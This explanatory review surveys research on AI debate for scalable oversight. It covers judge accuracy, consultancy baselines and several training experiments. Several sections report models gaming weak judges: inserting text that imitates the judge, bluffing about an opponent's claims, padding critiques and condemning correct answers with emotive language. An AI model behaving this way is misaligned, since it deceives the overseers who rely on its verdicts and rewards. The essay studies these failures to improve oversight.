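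Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since the prover gains little from false claims either way. Beth Barnes, who led the original debates, replied below the forum post that the protocol doesn't solve her examples. The original problem was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always have been safe by rejecting both. She noted that requiring stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Her objection seems right, because the protocol stops the prover from gaining by obfuscation but doesn't help the judge accept true claims whose arguments look similar to obfuscated ones.

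In mathematics, it may also be possible to recover those claims by requiring proofs that a computer can check and leaving only the less precise claims to the debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest. But many fragile claims aren't mathematical. In the drug review, the claim that most trials favour the drug may be stable, but the claim that the review omits no important unfavourable trial is fragile.

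The estimator can also do little about omissions. If he finds the missing trial, he can give a low probability to the subclaim about that registry entry, but the rules don't let him show the trial to the judge. Alice chooses where the debate goes next, so she can avoid that entry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the arguments and counterarguments of the 2018 design.

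A prover can make some fragile arguments stable by supplying several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. The evidence must be independent because five trials that share a faulty blood test may all be wrong together. The protocol doesn't check for independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this technique makes safety, not just usefulness, depend on it. They ask whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

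Shared errors in human judgement cause a similar problem. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined judges who find gloomy-sounding claims less believable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could steer the debate to one that people misjudge. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judges or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and can make the result unsafe even if training goes as intended.

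Nobody has measured how much open-ended work rests on stable arguments. Li and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, distrust arguments that a single wrong human judgement would overturn. That is reasonable for a literature survey, but their own example of an AI system doing social science includes an unstated rule against testing hundreds of subgroups and reporting the most surprising result. A single breach of that rule could ruin an otherwise careful paper. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions couldn't rest on arguments small or robust enough to check, though Barnes later acknowledged that her honest debaters might have done better with more independent evidence.

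Jacob Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof, and the judge would decide whether it used a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could invent a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would probably use. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

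### An attempt to train the two roles

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. For both roles, they started from the same version of Llama with about 1 billion parameters, which is very small for 2026. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

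Brown-Cohen and colleagues had advised updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong opponent. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in each of up to 100 training rounds and the prover in every fifth. They simplified the estimator's task by training it on the larger models' verdicts instead of on its payoff in the game.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed from its starting version, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the passage.

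Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment is too small to establish that, since the smallest prover received only about 20 updates, and they list model size and computing power among its limitations. They also say that the results don't refute the theory. The debates were shallow, and nobody planted hidden flaws in them, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments. It does suggest that models may need to know how to split a claim sensibly and give honest probabilities for the parts before they can learn anything from the game. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator on well-formed subclaims first, and testing it against deliberately hidden flaws only once it gives reliable probabilities.

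## Whether weak judges decide better after a debate

Guan and Hou tried to train debaters, but most debate experiments don't. Instead, researchers instruct people or existing language models to debate a question with a known answer, show the debate to a judge, and count how often the judge is right. This is much cheaper than training, and it tests whether the judge does better than guessing, which is necessary for training to reward honesty.

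### Two ways to make a judge weak

To test debate on questions whose answers are known, researchers need a judge who is weaker than the debaters.

One way to make the judge weaker than the debaters is to hide a text from it. The debaters read a story and argue over the answer to a question about it, while the judge sees only the question, their arguments and the passages they quote. A program checks that each quotation is genuine. The other way is to use a less capable model as the judge and show it everything. In a variant, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery gave the debaters a calculator that the judge couldn't use (*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, 2025).

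A judge who can't see the text lacks facts, so almost any relevant quotation helps. A less capable judge may have all the facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them. The drug review involves both problems, because the missing trial is a hidden fact and deciding whether its result undermines the review takes skill.

Researchers compare debate with two baselines. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer. Usually the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, which is known as random consultancy. It represents a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell which answers are correct, the model learns to sound right. Random consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the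 wrong answer. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend.

### Early results with hidden stories

The first experiments with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw selected passages, and others saw those passages with a written argument for each of two answers. The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Judges who saw only the passages answered 74.8% of questions correctly, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments answered 72.2% correctly, a difference that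 was not statistically significant.

Results improved when the judges couldn't see the story at all and the debates were longer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters.

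| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, people judging (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, models judging (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

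In the human debates, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of judges' mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who had read the story could have quoted that evidence.

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

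*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these gains depended on hiding the text. It used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Debate beat random consultancy on every kind of task. On tasks with a hidden text, judges also did better with debate than unaided, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it could read the text.

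When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped much less. On text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse than when it answered alone. Much of the benefit in the earlier studies therefore came from the debaters finding relevant passages. That is useful to a judge who can't search, but those results don't show that debate helps a judge follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

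### Why accuracy can mislead

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge can score well without overseeing anything. In their test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed the model would be over 90% accurate but would also accept every wrong answer the model argued for.

They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by telling the truth:

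agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after hearing the system argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing the system argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the system does slightly better by arguing for the right answer. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

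In a small trial with 100 questions, debate scored highest of the methods tested. Consultancy did worse than a judge who ignored the AI system, apparently because questioning the consultant gave it more chances to mislead the judge.

### Code, logic and mathematics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returns to the harder case in which the judge sees everything but is less capable. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it and gives reasons. Both then make further speeches, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than random consultancy because no model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

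The paper covers 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, which ask for the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". For each verdict, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. If 60.8% of the proposed answers are right, a judge that calls every answer correct has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never catches a wrong answer.

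| Task | Debaters | Judge | Full debate | Answer and one critique | Full consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
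| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count a gain from debate over full consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. The maths results look weaker on the harder test in the last column, which compares debate with showing the judge only the answer. For gpt-oss, the judge did just as well with the answer alone as with a debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate's lead shrinks from 15.5 points to 4.9. In both cases, the consultant's speeches had made the judge's decisions worse, and much of debate's apparent gain came from avoiding that harm.

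Debate did better than either baseline in both logic results and in the larger Qwen pairing's result on code. In those three cases, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more right ones. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap, but a simpler prompt for the judge roughly halved it, from 14.0 points to 7.3.

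#### The critic's first message

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening message. In those three cases, judges who saw only the answer and one critique gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time.

Other studies also found that longer debates added little. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one, and judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were as accurate after one turn as after two. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra turn helped a weakened judge when the debaters were being trained.

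Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the questions may be too simple for more turns to help. One message is enough to refute a wrong answer to a programming problem, by giving an input that breaks the program. The prime-counting game needed seven rounds because each round halved the range in dispute. Nothing in these experiments forces the speeches to narrow the dispute, so they may just repeat it.

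#### How capable the judge has to be

Elasky and colleagues think a judge has to be capable enough to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict, they measured how often it had worked through the problem itself. It had done so in 78–100% of these transcripts in the three clear successes. On code, gpt-oss-20B did so 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

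This capability floor depends on more than how many problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own but benefited greatly from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it wasn't in the two code pairings that failed. The judges in those pairings also stopped checking, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. According to the paper, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

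The successful judges ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so using the critic's opinion alone would have given almost the same result. The researchers later wrote that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop is probably due to the critic making its mistakes on harder problems. But the figures suggest that even a judge that works through the problem itself may not be able to resist a mistaken critic, let alone a dishonest one.

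### Debate or a scaffolded grader?

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, raised this problem in a comment on the post. The critic reasons its way to a stance, which may be agreement with the proposer, and both debaters can see why it chose that stance. Michael wrote that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with the help of extra prompting steps. He argued that scalable oversight research needs to test adversarial settings, where somebody is trying to win.

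Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial. They chose it because open consultancy is a more realistic baseline, and they plan to train models on both cooperative and zero-sum versions. In the cooperative version, the proposer and critic would win or lose reward when they disagree. When they agree, they would get nothing, or lose reward if both were wrong. But open-ended work has no answer key, so the penalty would depend on the judge noticing the error.

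Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it rewards judges who use both verdicts about equally and consultancy pushes judges towards approval. The researchers replied that debate also improved plain accuracy, by about 11 points for both logic pairings and 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code. On maths, the gains were 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The five gains over full consultancy also remained significant on Youden's J, which adds the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers and subtracts 1, so that random guessing scores zero.

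That answers the statistical objection, but Michael's main point still holds. In an earlier talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he named the lack of positive results on tasks without a hidden text as a gap in the evidence. Elasky and colleagues help fill that gap by showing that an independent critique can help a less capable judge that sees everything, but they don't show that a judge can cope with a critic that tries to mislead it.

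Another commenter noted that every judge came from the same model family as its debaters. Related models may understand each other's explanations better, but they may also miss the same errors. The researchers thought the second effect was more likely and said they would test judges and debaters from different families.

### People changed their minds, but most AI judges didn't

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who start with a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s only concerned exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing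 market.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence, read the debate, then chose again. The study took several precautions:

- About half the people in each condition started with the correct general belief and half with the wrong one.
- Each person judged only one debate, so lessons from one couldn't affect another.
- The researchers ran every debate in both orders, in case judges favoured the first or last speaker.
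- The debaters didn't know what the judge believed.
- Each debater had to keep to one consistent account of the subject, so that both couldn't drift towards the same position.

In all, 507 people took part across five conditions. Some judged alone, some discussed the debate with other people or with AI models, and others talked to a single consultant.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
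|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one person | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one person | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

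The improvements were statistically significant when one person judged a debate and for both kinds of vote. The failure of consultancy is consistent with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which found that when people had low confidence, models in one-to-one conversations were equally persuasive arguing for truths or falsehoods.

The main result is encouraging, but it rests on a small group. The percentages for individual judges are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. The starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the 16-point rise may be due to chance. The final accuracy, about 58%, was only modestly better than guessing. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, though, since 74% of people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right.

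In this experiment, voting improved accuracy, while discussion among people left it almost unchanged. The researchers produced the votes by combining judgements they had already collected. A vote can cancel out mistakes that people make independently, whereas a discussion can spread one person's mistake to the others.

#### AI judges

The AI judges showed no general improvement. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

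These results aren't directly comparable with the human ones because most of the larger models could answer at least 85% of the questions correctly beforehand, which left them much less room to improve. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Accuracy then rose significantly for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for the other three larger models. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But a model told to believe something false may ignore good arguments because it is following instructions, so these results may be weak evidence of how it treats its own mistakes.

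Adding more AI judges didn't help either. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and no form of voting produced a significant gain. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-copy panels, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

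Mixing different models and personas reversed that pattern. Correct minorities gave in 18.7% of the time, while wrong ones came round 25.8% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A panel therefore seems to need judges who make different mistakes, rather than seven copies of one model.

### Letting the debaters agree

If a weak judge can't follow an argument between experts, the experts might settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method based on human mediation:

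1. Two models, called consultants, answer the same question independently. The experiment uses only questions on which they disagree and one of them is right.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step on which they differ.
3. Each reconsiders, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

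In the debate version, each model has to keep defending its original answer. The study used 620 hard multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level or beyond. The two pairs of consultants were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
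| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant's original answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set. Debate did no better than choosing at random between the two consultants' answers. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair to see whether this depended on the judge. Disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each question set, but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. They suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching experts argue, while weaker ones find it easier to accept a conclusion the experts have already reached.

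The consultants agreed on about 98% of the questions, and the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it behaved much like a judge who always believes the AI system. The result therefore mostly measures how often the consultants settled on the right answer. On average, they did slightly worse than the better consultant had done alone.

The models sometimes persuaded each other to abandon correct answers. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judge accuracy was about 38% after GPT-4o and Claude debated, compared with 57% when the judge read their arguments separately. The researchers call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. They assume that the consultants are generally honest and follow instructions, and say that both methods are vulnerable if they aren't.

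### Rivalry, decomposition or a second opinion?

Debate combines rivalry, which gives the debaters a reason to look for flaws, with decomposition, which reduces a large dispute to a small one the judge can settle. It would be useful to know which of the two helps the judge.

In the 2026 experiments without a hidden text, rivalry doesn't seem necessary. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree and still helped capable judges. Jiang and colleagues' weak judges did better with two separate arguments than with a debate, so forcing honest models to keep contradicting each other may only have confused the judges.

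These results don't isolate the effect of decomposition, because neither study compared a method that breaks up the dispute with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Disagreement resolution looks for a crux, but the judge hardly ever had to decide one. In the runs with GPT-4o mini as the judge, only 12 questions ended with the consultants still disagreeing. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments sometimes pointed to one failing input, which gives the judge a smaller task, but they didn't narrow the dispute through a series of steps as in the prime-counting game.

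A simpler explanation fits both studies. A second capable model examined the answer independently, and the verdict improved when the judge or the other model could use what it found. Rivalry may still matter, because it is meant to protect the judge when someone is dishonest. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this when they let a model choose which answer to defend, with and without an opponent. Having an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the model chose correctly, but much more likely to catch the error when it chose wrongly.

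### Questions with known answers

Experiments of this kind can show whether a particular judge gives better verdicts after reading what particular debaters wrote. They can also compare formats with few resources and identify judges that stop checking as soon as a critic appears. These results are useful to have before anyone uses the verdicts as rewards.

These studies are much weaker evidence about open-ended work. In the hidden-story experiments, both debaters had the whole text, which was short enough to read in one sitting, and knew that one of two given answers was right. An opponent of the drug review has to decide which registries to search without knowing whether there is anything to find. None of these studies tested whether a critic would notice a planted omission. Elasky and colleagues describe the use of debate on research proposals and experimental designs as a hypothesis that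 their results don't test.

Prompted models may also be unusually poor liars, because their developers trained them to be honest and helpful. In an experiment by Michael and colleagues with GPT-4 as the consultant, human judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Its lies were clumsy enough for judges to recognize. Skilled human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer.

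Khan and colleagues' method of choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments put some pressure on the debaters to win and made judges more accurate. But the model writing those arguments did not learn between debates. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts can learn which mistakes a judge makes repeatedly, including ones that no prompt would have told it to exploit.

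## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Training debaters is a harder test of a judge than prompting them, because debaters in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In each round, two debaters argue about a question, the judge gives a verdict, and an algorithm adjusts both debaters' weights so that they argue slightly more like the winner. If the judge tends to trust confident language, the debater who sounds more confident wins more often, and the updates make both debaters sound more confident.

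Reward hacking is when a system learns to earn a high reward without doing its task well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used self-play to train a language model against a judge that had no reference answers. The judge went from passing 72% of the model's answers to passing 94%, but the model's accuracy stayed at 20%.

Supporters of debate hope that an opponent can keep a debater from fooling the judge, because the opponent can expose the trick. The first attempt to train debaters, in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Both projects used questions about stories hidden from the judge and assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time. Because the debaters did not choose their answers, the projects could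 test whether training helps the judge, but not whether it makes a model choose better answers.

### Training against a weaker judge

Google DeepMind tested that in August 2026 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as another model's rewards. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The judge stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

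They compared three formats:

- **A:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- **AB:** Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** Alice also replies to Bob's criticism.

One network played both debaters, Alice and Bob, and each player's reasoning was hidden from the judge and the other player. The judge gave eight independent verdicts per debate. If six favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model directly on the answer key.

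To track the judge's reliability, they compared its verdicts with the answer key throughout training, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.61. If Alice learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 68 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.15. Her average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, although she still gives only 70 right answers.

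Something like this happened in format A, where Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. Her solutions began to include text that imitated the judge or Bob, and almost all of them did so by 60% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob participating, the judge's MCC held up for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. On problems outside the training set, peak accuracy was 72.6% in format A, 74.7% in format AB and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate confidence in it by treating several attempts at one problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important, because on open-ended work nobody can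 see when accuracy peaks, so developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Another experiment suggests why models learn to hack the judge so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. Models trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap in reward between new and familiar problems. This may be because the same weakness in the judge can be exploited on every problem, even though the mathematics differs.

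Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. To check for this, the researchers also pitted versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training against each other. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of cycling.

### The critic's advantage

These results depended on a limit on the length of Bob's criticism. In preliminary experiments without one, Bob exploited the judge's preference for long answers by writing longer and longer critiques. He won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward for any excess. This stabilised training, but they think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

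The limit also restricts honest criticism. In 150 words, a critic of the drug review could identify the missing trial and report its result, but might not have room to explain why a subtle statistical error changes the review's conclusion. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and want to find less restrictive ways to balance the game.

Even with the limit, Bob quibbled over the wording of problems as well as pointing out genuine gaps in Alice's reasoning, and at 150 words he became more aggressive. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely did later, because conceding lowered his reward. The same pressure could also help. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This is a mild test, though, because a learned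 goal may be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team explain why they can tolerate some dishonesty from Bob. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer. Bob is there to attack that answer as strongly as possible, and they compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. He also moves second, so he can tailor his attack to her solution, while she must prepare for any attack he might make. This seems reasonable as long as right answers survive his attacks more often than wrong ones. If he can defeat both equally well, training against him doesn't teach Alice to get the mathematics right.

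A separate test suggests that the judge was part of the problem, since it may not recognise an error that a debater has found. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the answer key, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

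#### A judge that can barely check

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The judge now stayed most reliable in format ABA, then AB, then A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

In format AB, Bob often bluffed, for example by claiming Alice had written things she hadn't, and he easily swayed the weakened judge. When Alice could reply, she brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics, although she adopted some of Bob's emphatic style. With that reply, her accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy under the normal judge in format AB. An extra turn can therefore partly make up for a weak judge, even when neither player argues particularly well.

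Two simpler ideas failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps reduced her accuracy. Debates with a critic that did not learn were no better than format A, so the researchers concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

### Better answers from a worse judge

The accuracy of proposed solutions can also rise while the judge gets worse. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, a proposer gave a solution and a critic attacked it. A longer version added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

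In both versions, the proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on the answer key. But in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then reversed itself in its final message, when the proposer could no longer reply.

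The proposer could keep learning because its reward was relative. The algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that earned more than the average. Suppose four are right and four are wrong, and the judge accepts right answers 20% of the time and wrong ones 4% of the time. The average is 12%, so right answers are 8 points above it and wrong ones 8 points below. Training can therefore favour right answers even when the judge rejects most of them. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, all eight attempts earn the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

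Wells and colleagues trace the problem to the rules of the game, under which the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and always speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make the game reliable or just lead to subtler exploits.

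The same thing happened more slowly when they used the debaters' own starting model as the judge. Debate had no clear advantage in accuracy with this judge, which could identify almost all correct answers from the start. The published curves come from one training run per method, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic. The critic's behaviour may be the more informative result, especially since Google DeepMind saw something similar with different models and harder problems.

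### Convincing before accurate

A cheaper experiment can show whether persuasiveness grows faster than accuracy. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many answers to each question and favoured those the judge liked most, without changing the model's weights. This method, called best-of-n, draws n answers at random from a pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the pool contains N answers and r is an answer's rank, counting from the worst, its chance of being the one kept is:

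(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50, the judge's top-rated solution has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Raising n therefore selects more strongly for solutions the judge rates highly. The researchers selected critiques in the same way, but favoured those that most reduced the judge's confidence in the solution.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and a Qwen3.6 model as the main judge, on 28 questions from collections of programming problems, coloured-grid puzzles and mathematical proofs written for a computer to check. On the programming problems, stronger selection without a critic made answers more convincing but less accurate. On the grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Whether debaters become convincing faster than they become accurate therefore depends on the task and on how well the judge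 can assess it.

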